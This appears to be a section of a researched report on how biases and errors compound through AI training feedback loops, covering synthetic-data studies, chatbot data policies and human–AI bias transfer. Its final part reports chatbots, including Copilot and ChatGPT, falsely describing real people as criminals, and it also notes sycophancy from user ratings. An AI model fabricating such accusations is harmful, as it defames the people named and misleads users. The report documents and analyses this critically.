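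Models from different companies also train on one another's output, because crawlers collect text from all of them. Vu and colleagues found that this can help a model by exposing it to things missing from its own data, but can also make the models perform more alike. The mixture dilutes errors that only one model makes. If a quarter of a corpus is synthetic and five models contribute equally, each supplies only 5 percent of the text. But all five may share many errors, because their developers train them on overlapping parts of the web, and mixing their output does not dilute those.

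## How biases about groups grow from one model to the next

Models from different companies share stereotypes because they all learn from human text that is full of them. A program that favours common answers tends to weaken rare false claims but strengthens stereotypes, because stereotypes are common. Checking facts doesn't help much either, because a biased model's statements can all be true.

### Why quality scores can miss a growing bias

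Suppose 80 percent of the biographies of nurses in a corpus are about women. A model that matches the corpus and samples at a temperature of 1 will also write about women 80 percent of the time on average, so retraining on its output doesn't change the average share. At a temperature of 0.5, the share rises to 94 percent, and retraining on that output and sampling at 0.5 again raises it to 99.6 percent. Even at 0.9, which is close to ordinary sampling, five rounds raise it to 91 percent.

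*Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an early study of this problem, opens with an example in which an image-tagging model labels female doctors as nurses, the labels end up online, and a later model learns from them. It found that feedback significantly amplified gender bias in a task where a model labels who is doing what in a picture. How much a bias grew depended closely on whether the model's outputs behaved like samples from its training data. In experiments with text, toxic language and repetition grew, but much less with ordinary sampling than with beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence. Beam search favours common patterns, much as a low temperature does, so this result fits the nurse example.

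In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied "model-induced distribution shifts", in which the outputs of earlier models pollute the training sets of later ones. They found that these outputs carry mistakes and biases into the data, and that later models can lose both accuracy and fairness.

The most common measure of a language model's quality can improve while this happens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

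$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. Stereotyped text is easier to predict. If 80 percent of nurses in a text are "she" and the rest are "he", the best possible perplexity for the pronoun is 1.65, and if 94 percent are "she", it falls to 1.25. A developer who tests each model on the latest corpus would see the score improve because the corpus had become more stereotyped.

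### Biographies written by a small model

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows before a model visibly gets worse. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's gender and profession. They then had the model write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

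In recursive runs, each round continued training the latest model. In the other runs, each round started again from the same earlier model, so a bias could pass from one round to the next only through the training text. The runs also differed in their prompts. In seeded runs, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, which left about half of each biography human-written. In few-shot runs, it was given three human-written biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one.

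To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies that it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession $c$, they compared the shares of men and women whose profession the model got right, $\text{TPR}_{c,m}$ and $\text{TPR}_{c,f}$. The equal-opportunity gap combines the differences in percentage points:

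$$\text{EO gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\left(\text{TPR}_{c,m} - \text{TPR}_{c,f}\right)^2}$$

A gap of zero means the model recognises men and women equally often in every profession. The researchers tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as law and medicine. Guessing gives a score of about 25 percent.

| Training | Final gap | Highest gap | Final perplexity | Final MMLU score | Professions right |
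|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, first round only | 13.18 | 13.18 | 16.07 | 42.14% | 80.05% |
| Human text, repeated | 12.57 | 13.18 | 12.01 | 34.57% | 74.28% |
| Recursive, seeded | 19.38 | 20.37 | 10.55 | 32.08% | 77.38% |
| Recursive, few-shot | 13.45 | 18.82 | 11.30 | 24.63% | 71.66% |
| Restarted, seeded | 17.92 | 18.34 | 15.64 | 39.14% | 77.96% |
| Restarted, few-shot | 18.90 | 19.66 | 14.32 | 37.31% | 81.76% |

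Proskurina and colleagues emphasise the recursive seeded runs, in which the average gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 while perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55. Some occupations changed much more. Before training on the biographies, the model recognised male and female attorneys equally well. After one round of human text it recognised the men 20.5 points more often, and after five rounds of synthetic text 49 points more often. The only alternative to attorney was paralegal. For nurses, the model recognised women more often, and the difference grew from about 9 points to 43.

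The opening words of a biography often reveal the person's gender, so the seeded runs probably didn't change the number of male nurses much. More likely, the model changed what it wrote about them, for instance by continuing a male nurse's biography as if he were a doctor. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Did the bias come first?

They conclude that fairness declines before general ability does, and propose treating a growing gap as an early warning. The runs with repeated human text support part of this. The gap in those runs stayed between 11 and 13 points, so repeated training alone doesn't explain why it grew in the other runs.

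The fall in perplexity is weaker evidence, because the researchers computed it on each round's own training data. Perplexity also fell, to 12.01, when the model trained repeatedly on the same human-written biographies and fitted them more closely, yet its MMLU score dropped. A falling perplexity therefore doesn't establish that the model was still sound when the gap grew.

MMLU scores are a better guide to the timing, but the evidence from them is mixed. In the first recursive seeded round, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely moved, which fits the researchers' account. The gap then stayed almost level for two rounds. Its largest jump, from 15.9 to 20.4, came in the fourth round, when the MMLU score had already fallen from 42 to below 36 percent. By the end, the model had lost 10 points on MMLU, but most of that loss probably came from training only on short biographies,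 since training on repeated human text lowered the score by 7.6 points.

The restarted few-shot runs support the researchers' claim better than the ones they emphasise, because the model's bias grew without much damage to its other abilities. The gap rose from 13.18 to 18.90, while the MMLU score fell by less than 5 points and the model became slightly better at picking professions.

In the recursive few-shot runs, the gap between men and women rose to 18.82 in two rounds and then returned almost to its starting point. By then the model was guessing on MMLU and picked the right profession less often. A model that always guesses is equally accurate for men and women, so the gap can shrink because the model has lost ability. But this model could still tell many professions apart, and some of its biases were growing. The advantage for female teachers grew from under 1 point to 25, while the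 difference for attorneys disappeared.

Because the formula squares the differences, a few professions can dominate the result. In the recursive seeded runs, attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the sum of squares. Photographers had no gap at the start or the end, and the gap for pastors was slightly smaller at the end. Some results look noisy. In one restarted run, the difference for people who work as models went from 46 points in favour of men to 12 points in favour of women in a single round.

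Two other tests of gender bias gave opposite results. CrowS-Pairs presents two nearly identical sentences and measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped one. In the recursive seeded runs, this share rose from 57.8 to 61.3 percent in the first round but ended at 55.6 percent. SoFA, which measures how much the probability of a stereotype varies with the group it mentions, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. A developer could therefore report that bias in the same model grew or shrank, depending on which test they chose.

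The study tested one very small model, one kind of text and one pair of genders, so it can't establish how fast bias would grow in a large commercial model. The experiments also trained the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on little besides biographies, while a developer would mix such text into a much larger corpus.

### Political bias in news articles

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found a similar pattern with political bias. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a continuation for each piece of these articles, and the researchers trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this until they had ten rounds of synthetic text. A separate program, trained on other articles from the same collection, classified the political leaning of the output.

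Before any training, 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles leaned right. Training on the balanced human articles raised the share to 53.7 percent instead of lowering it to a third, and training on synthetic text raised it further, to a peak of 67.6 percent in the sixth round. The wording of individual articles changed too. One original article examined the electoral dilemmas behind Donald Trump's immigration policy and used the term "undocumented immigrant". The first trained model wrote "illegal immigrants", and by the fourth round of synthetic text the article was mostly praise of Trump.

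The text also became worse, and by the tenth round it was largely incoherent. Perplexity still improved, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore used a program that rates each sentence from noise to clean prose, and the text's scores fell.

To make the experiment easier to reproduce, the researchers had their model always choose the most probable next token. This favours common patterns as strongly as possible, so the effect may be a different size in chatbots, which normally sample from the probable tokens. However, in an early version of the experiment, the rightward shift also appeared with two other ways of generating text.

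Wang and colleagues also tried to stop the loop by keeping a random 10 percent of the real articles in every round. This controlled both the loss of quality and the growth of bias when the original articles were politically balanced. When all the original articles were centrist, it preserved quality but did not stop the model's bias from growing. This makes sense, because human text pulls a model towards whatever political balance that text has. A sample of centrist articles can teach a model to write coherent sentences, but it contains no left-wing or right-wing articles to counter a growing bias.

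They conclude that growing bias and model collapse have different causes. In the published version of the paper, they support this with simulations in which bias grows even without sampling errors, the random losses that drive much of model collapse. They also found that changes in bias and in text quality went along with changes in largely different sets of neurons, the small computing units inside the model. The neuron evidence is only correlational, but even without it, a developer who has prevented collapse would still have to test for bias separately.

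### Experiments in which the bias did not grow

Other researchers found that most traits stay level or fade. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave each starting model one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, cynicism about human nature and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They trained each new model on its predecessor's output and had another model score the trait's strength from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

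Only 12 of 270 trials met this standard when the models wrote free-form documents, the closest of these experiments to the corpus loop. The exceptions were fragile. In a related experiment with chat answers, optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of it but almost vanished by the sixth round when they started with 26. With more data, traits tended to persist without growing, in some runs for 20 rounds. Where a trait did grow, the text usually became incoherent, and one very optimistic model eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

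The result changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization, in which a language model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to imitate users who keep preferring the newer version. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the last model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original. The direction of the preference never changed, so each round of continued training could add to the effect of earlier rounds, much as repeated curation does in the theory of Ferbach and colleagues.

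These results are a reason for caution about generalising from the biographies, but they don't contradict the biography findings. None of the seven traits is a bias about a social group, and a small, steady rise would count as no amplification under the 15-point rule. The researchers also introduced the traits with a small set of examples, while a model learns to associate women with nursing from a vast amount of text during pre-training, which may make that association harder to lose. Restarting each round was also less effective against gender bias, since the gap still grew in both of Proskurina and colleagues' restarted conditions.

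Bias can also rise or fall depending on its starting level. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, had Google's small Gemma-2-2b model expand 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's duties, into 6,250 over three generations. They fed the generated text back into the model without retraining it. Using a second model to compare meanings, they counted an instruction as biased if it was much closer to typical male examples than to female ones, or the reverse. The share of biased instructions rose from 8.0 to 10.9 percent when it started low and fell from 27.3 to 20.3 percent when it started high.

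They infer that the text drifts towards a level of bias specific to the model, around 11 to 13 percent. The high-bias text was still well above that level when the experiment ended, so the common level is an extrapolation. But a simpler count of stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs rose from 20 to 34 percent in the low-bias text and barely changed in the high-bias text. Still, a model-specific level could help explain why GPT-2 leaned further right after training on balanced news. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* draws a parallel with human culture, where each generation learns from what the previous one produced and what people find easy to learn can become dominant over time.

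Kattamuri and colleagues greatly reduced bias, by one measure, by adding a gender-swapped version of each gendered prompt, such as "male nurse" or "female engineer". They trained a simple classifier to predict gender associations from the instructions, and the difference between its probabilities for male and female fell by 91 percent on average. Part of this drop probably follows from the method, since pairing every prompt with its opposite produces equal numbers of both. The drop was only 32 percent for the text that started with the most bias. Filtering out strongly stereotyped instructions worked less reliably, and in one condition it doubled the classifier's bias score. The researchers suggest that the filter also removed useful, varied examples.

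### Whether commercial models are becoming more biased

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that biases have often worsened in later commercial models and compound from one generation to the next. They distinguish overt bias, which a model expresses when asked directly about a group, from covert bias, which affects its decisions when the group isn't named. In research they cite, models described African Americans positively when asked, but assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and were more likely to convict them than speakers of Standard American English who said the same things. They argue that alignment training reduces overt bias but leaves covert bias in place.

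If that is right, the tests developers are most likely to run could hide the problem. But a rise in bias between commercial models isn't evidence that the corpus loop caused it. A new model usually differs from the last in its size, data and feedback, and any of these could increase a bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to give outside researchers access to models from successive stages of training and to keep older models available, which would let researchers separate these causes.

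### The choices behind an acquired bias

The biases in these experiments grew out of decisions people made for ordinary reasons. Nobody told a model that attorneys are men or that the news should lean right. Proskurina and colleagues balanced their corpus by profession but not by gender, and in their test data about 91 percent of the nurses are women. Wang and colleagues chose the most probable tokens to make their work reproducible. A commercial developer might lower the temperature to get tidier synthetic text, or continue training last year's model because starting again costs more.

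An acquired bias can therefore grow without anyone intending it and still depend on choices about data and training that someone could have made differently. Some of those choices concern what to measure, since a developer who looks only at perplexity may see steady improvement. Wyllie and colleagues blame unfair feedback loops partly on the belief that machine-learning systems are inherently neutral and objective, which gives people little reason to check for bias.

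Keeping synthetic text out of the training data would not eliminate the bias, because the model trained only on human biographies still had a gap of about 12 points. To remove that gap, a developer would have to decide what the model should do, such as recognise male and female attorneys equally often, and then train and test it for that.

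## What users add to the loop

Developers decide how to train a model, but users supply some of the material. Users' prompts can reach a later model if the developer trains on conversations, and their ratings can reach it through the reward model. Text they publish reaches it through a crawler or a search engine. When users believe what they have read, that belief can reach the model indirectly, by affecting what they ask, how they rate the answers and what they write afterwards.

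### Training on conversations

A falsehood can return to a model without anyone publishing it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year Turley went to Alaska, a trip that never happened, and the chatbot names one. The transcript now contains a false premise and a false answer. A privacy setting partly determines whether a later model can learn from it.

In personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Gemini's equivalent, Keep Activity, is on by default for adults, according to a Google help page quoted by Notebookcheck. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists training AI models among the setting's uses.

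Until it changed its policy in 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude users' conversations only if they had switched the setting on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the new policy as permitting training unless the user objects. Anthropic (2025) told existing users that after 8 October they would have to choose a setting to continue using Claude. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* still presents training as something users choose to allow.

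| Chatbot | Training on personal chats | What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can add | Chats that stay out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | The entire conversation, even after an opt-out | Temporary chats |
| Gemini | On by default for adults | The last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep Activity off | Temporary chats |
| Claude | Depends on the user's selection; outsiders call it opt-out | The entire conversation, which Anthropic stores for up to five years | Incognito chats |

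A study publicised by Stanford University (2025) found that six leading American developers feed users' inputs back into their models, some without offering a way to opt out. Tom's Guide compared six chatbots, including Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and Grok, and found no industry standard. Business customers generally have more protection. OpenAI excludes their conversations from training unless they opt in, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

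Opting out doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the company will leave a user's stored chats out of future training, but that the chats remain part of training already under way and of finished models. If the user posts the chatbot's answer on a forum, a web crawler can still collect it, whatever the account's settings are.

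Ratings are an exception to the opt-out, as the table shows. Someone who has switched training off and then presses thumbs-down on a false answer may still be submitting the conversation that contains it for training. These ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes models more sycophantic.

The effect of a false answer depends on how the developer uses the conversation. Training a model to imitate the transcript would pass the false answer on, but training it on the user's question with a better answer written by a person could correct it. Google's human reviewers do something similar when they check some responses for inaccuracy and suggest better ones. The companies reserve the right to train on conversations, but users can't tell from the notices whether or how theirs were used for training.

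### A small bias passed from people to a model and back

Beliefs are harder to observe than prompts or ratings, and the most direct evidence about them comes from laboratory experiments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, and most of this small bias came from their early answers.

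The researchers then trained an image-recognition neural network on these 5,000 judgements. It classified 65 percent of 300 new sets as "more sad". When trained on correct labels instead, the same network was right 96 percent of the time and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human answers.

The network enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When a program can't predict a person's answer from the faces, it will match the most answers by always giving the more common one. If labels are random except that 53 percent of them are "more sad", a program that always answers "more sad" will match 53 percent of them, while one that gives this answer 53 percent of the time will match only about 50.2 percent. Glickman and Sharot trained the network on labels like these, and it answered "more sad" every time. When they used accurate labels, 53 percent of which were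 "more sad", the network gave that answer 53 percent of the time.

Next, 50 new participants worked with the biased network. For each of 300 sets of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Beforehand, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. While they worked with the network, that share of their initial answers rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and weren't simply copying it.

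A chain of only people did not have this effect. A second group saw the first group's judgements and then answered "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers and did not become significantly more biased. Its members changed their answer in 11 percent of the cases where it differed from the other person's, compared with 33 percent for participants whose answer differed from the network's.

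The two chains differed in two ways. The network was more biased than the people, and participants knew that it was a program. To separate these causes, the researchers lied to participants about where the answers came from. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55.3 percent by the last block. Those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI reached 54.6 percent. Each cause alone produced roughly half of the full increase.

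In another experiment, participants estimated what share of a group of moving dots was going to the right. One program they worked with overestimated this share by 25 percentage points on average, and their own estimates shifted by about 2 points in the same direction. In a follow-up with only the biased program, participants' bias reached 5 points. An accurate program made people more accurate. Participants underestimated the biased program's influence, believing that the accurate one had influenced them more when the measured influence was the same.

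People can pick up a bias from published images too. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for portraits of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. Before seeing the portraits, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32 percent of trials. After seeing a series of them briefly, they did so in 38 percent. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

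None of this completes the loop, because nobody trained a second network on the influenced participants' answers. Those participants answered "more sad" 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 53 percent in the first network's training data, so a second network would probably have started with a larger bias. The researchers also don't know how long the effect lasts. People may be easier to sway about faces they saw for half a second than about things they know well.

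### Warning users about errors

If people don't notice the influence, a warning might help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to play clinicians and diagnose an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common in a tissue sample. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always those with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table gives their error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

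| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20 percent of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80 percent of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
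| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI advice at all | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment gives the clearest support for warnings. In the first, the group told about the 20 percent error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the later part of the AI phase. In the third, the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it helped afterwards, because the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI's advice, and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, which weakens this conclusion. The warnings in the first two experiments also did not measurably change how people classified new samples with equal amounts of both colours.

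The uninformed group in the first experiment guessed that 22 percent of the AI's advice was wrong, not far from the true 17 percent, but still made the most errors. Knowing how often a system errs doesn't tell a user which of its answers to reject. Participants could at least look at the sample themselves, and people without the AI found the task easy. A chatbot user who asks about a stranger's past usually has nothing comparable to look at.

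### When the model and its users learn from each other

Glickman and Sharot followed a bias through part of the loop once. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if the bias keeps circulating. They fear lock-in, where a population confidently holds a false belief and the loop between people and models keeps that belief in place.

In their mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown number. Every round, each user makes a new measurement, which is noisy but right on average. The users report their estimates to the AI, which combines them and reports the result back. Estimates with higher confidence, defined as one divided by the variance, count for more.

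Let $p_t$ be the confidence that a user has from their own measurements after $t$ rounds, $h_t$ the user's total confidence and $a_t$ the AI's. Leaving out any measurements by the AI itself, the rules are

$$h_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 a_t \qquad\qquad a_{t+1} = (N-1)\lambda_1 h_t$$

Here $\lambda_2$ is how much users trust the AI, and $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each user. The AI's trust represents how strongly the developer trains it on people's preferences. A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value.

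The trouble is double counting. A user treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly made of the user's own earlier reports. The AI makes the same mistake about the users. On each trip from the users to the AI and back, old confidence is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

the shared estimate will, with probability 1, never settle on the true value. If the product is 1 or less, it will. Above the threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate. The errors of the first few rounds therefore outweigh everything the users measure later. With 100 users, a trust just above 0.1 on each side is enough.

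A popular chatbot may not always lead to lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and this may also apply to the AI. If it gives all its users combined the weight of a single user, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI's evidence more than their own, regardless of the number of users.

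The theorem also doesn't determine how large the error is. If 100 users make independent errors, most of these cancel out, and the group typically locks in a value that is off by only about a tenth of one user's usual measurement error. A misconception that many users share would not cancel out, but the model excludes this case by assuming that measurements are right on average. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns without users, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both could work against lock-in.

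They then simulated the process in ordinary language, using a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. On all four topics, the opinions became more alike and ended near one extreme. In a debate about the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion rose from about the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to around 0.9.

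Averaging the opinions would have left them near the middle, so something else pushed them to one side, possibly the bias of the language model that simulated every person. The simulated people also received no new evidence, and the topics were mostly matters of opinion. The simulation therefore illustrates how views can converge, but it is weak evidence that real people would converge on a false statement of fact.

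### Did new ChatGPT versions narrow what people wrote?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. If the loop narrows people's ideas, their messages should become less varied, and this should happen faster after each new version of a model trained on recent human text.

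The researchers used language models to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters above. Their main analysis covers the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts $u$ and $v$. If the two usually have nothing in common but the tree itself, $D$ is close to 1. If all the concepts are identical, $D$ is 0.

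Over the year, diversity on this measure fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. On all three dates with enough data, the trend turned downward when the website switched to a newer version, though one of these results depended on how the researchers measured diversity. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users, controlling for factors such as language and conversation length. The estimated effect of updates was a reduction in diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

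Qiu and colleagues call this evidence early-stage and say it partially supports their hypothesis. They look for a sudden bend in a trend and assume that other influences change smoothly. But a news event or the start of a school term near a switch could abruptly change what people write about, and people may also move certain tasks from one model to another. The researchers doubt that rival companies' releases explain the bends, because the dates don't coincide, but they say they are not certain why diversity dropped.

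A simpler explanation is that a new version behaves differently. If it is better at some tasks or refuses more requests, people will change what they ask, even if the developer didn't train it on anything users wrote. To rule this out, a developer could randomly assign people to two versions that differ only in whether their training data includes what recent users wrote. Qiu and colleagues think that AI companies are best placed to run randomised experiments, and suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Even then, a fall in diversity would not measure false belief, because people can write about fewer subjects and still be right about all of them.

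### What a user can know

Users have good reason to know that chatbots make mistakes. Google warns that its Gemini apps can "hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual", including about people. Users will find it much harder to recognise when a particular answer repeats an old error. If the chatbot searched the web, a careful reader can at least open its sources. An answer from training looks the same whether it is based on a court record, repeats an earlier chatbot's invention or is a new guess.

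Users know even less about what their ratings do. They can read that a company may train on their feedback, but they can't tell whether it used a given rating or what the model learned from it. The effect also depends on other people's ratings and on the developer's training choices, which users can't see. OpenAI could see both, yet it recognised only after the release what the thumbs-up signal had probably done to GPT-4o, and users who pressed the button because an answer was pleasant had far less information.

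## What an output shows about any one person

A reader who can't check a chatbot's claim that someone committed a crime may still suspect that the claim has some basis. Whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on how the model came to connect the person's name with the crime.

### Two men described as criminals

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, typed his name and home town, Tübingen, into Microsoft's Copilot to see how the chatbot would pick up his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that these were defendants in trials he had covered. In a television report transcribed by the video platform alugha, he reads out two answers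 that could describe two different defendants, since one makes him a 54-year-old accused of abusing children and the other a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker.

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer who wrote the Nieman Lab article, thinks Bernklau's reports were in the training corpus, so the words most strongly associated with his name came from the crimes he wrote about. This is a presumption, since Microsoft doesn't publish the corpus. Copilot also searches the web. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* found that the sources Copilot listed included videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, and only one video by Bernklau himself. Training, web search or both could have linked his name to the crimes. Either way, the same mistake could affect lawyers, judges and anyone else whose work puts their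 name near those of defendants.

Something similar may have happened to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. When someone asked ChatGPT about his role in a bribery scandal, it apparently answered that he was involved in paying the bribes. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) reports that Hood was the whistleblower.

The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen is harder to explain, because he had no known connection with any crime. In August 2024 Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* prints the answer, which described two boys, aged 7 and 10, found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, Holmen had been convicted of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and was serving 21 years. The digital rights group noyb, which supports him, notes in *AI hallucinations*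 (2025) that the answer got his home town and the number and gender of his children right.

A model that has little text about a name can complete the description from text about similar people. News stories that give a private citizen's full name are often about a crime or an accident, and ChatGPT's answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen began by saying that he "gained attention due to a tragic event". This explanation fits the answer, but nobody has confirmed it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case linked to his name. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and noyb has published only a screenshot of the one answer, so his earlier messages may have supplied some of the true details. The Decoder asked five chatbots the question and could not reproduce the accusation.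 Holmen complained to Norway's data protection authority, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, reports no decision or fine.

### Why the accusation is not evidence

An accusation is evidence against someone only if it is more likely to appear when the person is guilty than when the person is innocent. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{accusation} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{accusation} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

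Suppose that 1,000 names often appear in reports of abuse trials. A hundred belong to offenders, and the rest to reporters, lawyers, judges and witnesses. If a chatbot cannot distinguish these roles and accuses one person in 20 regardless of role, it accuses 5 offenders and 45 innocent people. Ten percent of the accused are guilty, the same share as among all 1,000 names. The ratio is 1, so the accusation adds nothing to what a reader could infer from seeing the name in a trial report.

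The numbers are invented, but Copilot's answers about Bernklau fit this pattern, because his profession would fully explain them. An accusation can also depend on things unrelated to the person's conduct. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a test of whether that openly published model would accept a nonexistent lawsuit against a private person. The model almost always rejected the lawsuit, except in the one tested language with little training text. If a model's answers accuse someone in one language and clear the same person in another, the accusation depends at least partly on the language of the question.

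A better chatbot might accuse half of the 100 offenders and still only one in 20 of the 900 innocent people. Then 50 of its 95 accusations, or about 53 percent, would be right. Would that justify believing any one accusation? Philosophers and lawyers have argued about a very similar question since the 1970s.

### The rodeo and the taxi

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom had paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can tell who climbed over the fence. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is 50.1 percent, which seems to meet the civil standard of proof, "more probable than not". Yet Cohen thought it plainly unjust for a spectator to lose a lawsuit on this evidence. The organisers could use it to collect admission from all 1,000 spectators, although 499 had already paid. *The Incompatibility of Due Process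 and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) adds that by the 502nd judgement, at least one paying spectator must have lost. It argues that this makes even the first lawsuit unfair, because it rests on the same evidence.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, tried to work out what such evidence lacks. In her main example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She couldn't see its colour, but Red Cab operated six in ten of the taxis in town, so the probability that one of its taxis caused the accident is 60 percent. But most people are still reluctant to make the company pay. They would be less reluctant if a witness came forward who thought the taxi looked red.

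Thomson suggests that the witness's belief has the right kind of causal connection with the accident. If the taxi was red, its color explains why it looked red to the witness. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection, because the share would be 60 percent whichever taxi caused the accident. Evidence can also concern a possible cause of the accident. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening and the party had turned into a drunken brawl, that could help explain the accident.

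She calls evidence with such a connection individualised, and statistics can be evidence of this kind. If the racial composition of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. The statistics are then individualised evidence about that rejection, even though they describe a group.

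When a chatbot summarises a newspaper report of a man's conviction for a crime he committed, a causal chain leads from the crime to the summary. The summary is therefore individualised evidence against him, though possibly weak. In Bernklau's case, the chain starts with other people's crimes, runs through his work as a reporter, and includes no crime by him against a child. The two kinds of answer can look alike, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone which history it has. A source that names the man and the verdict would help, but a list of irrelevant videos would not.

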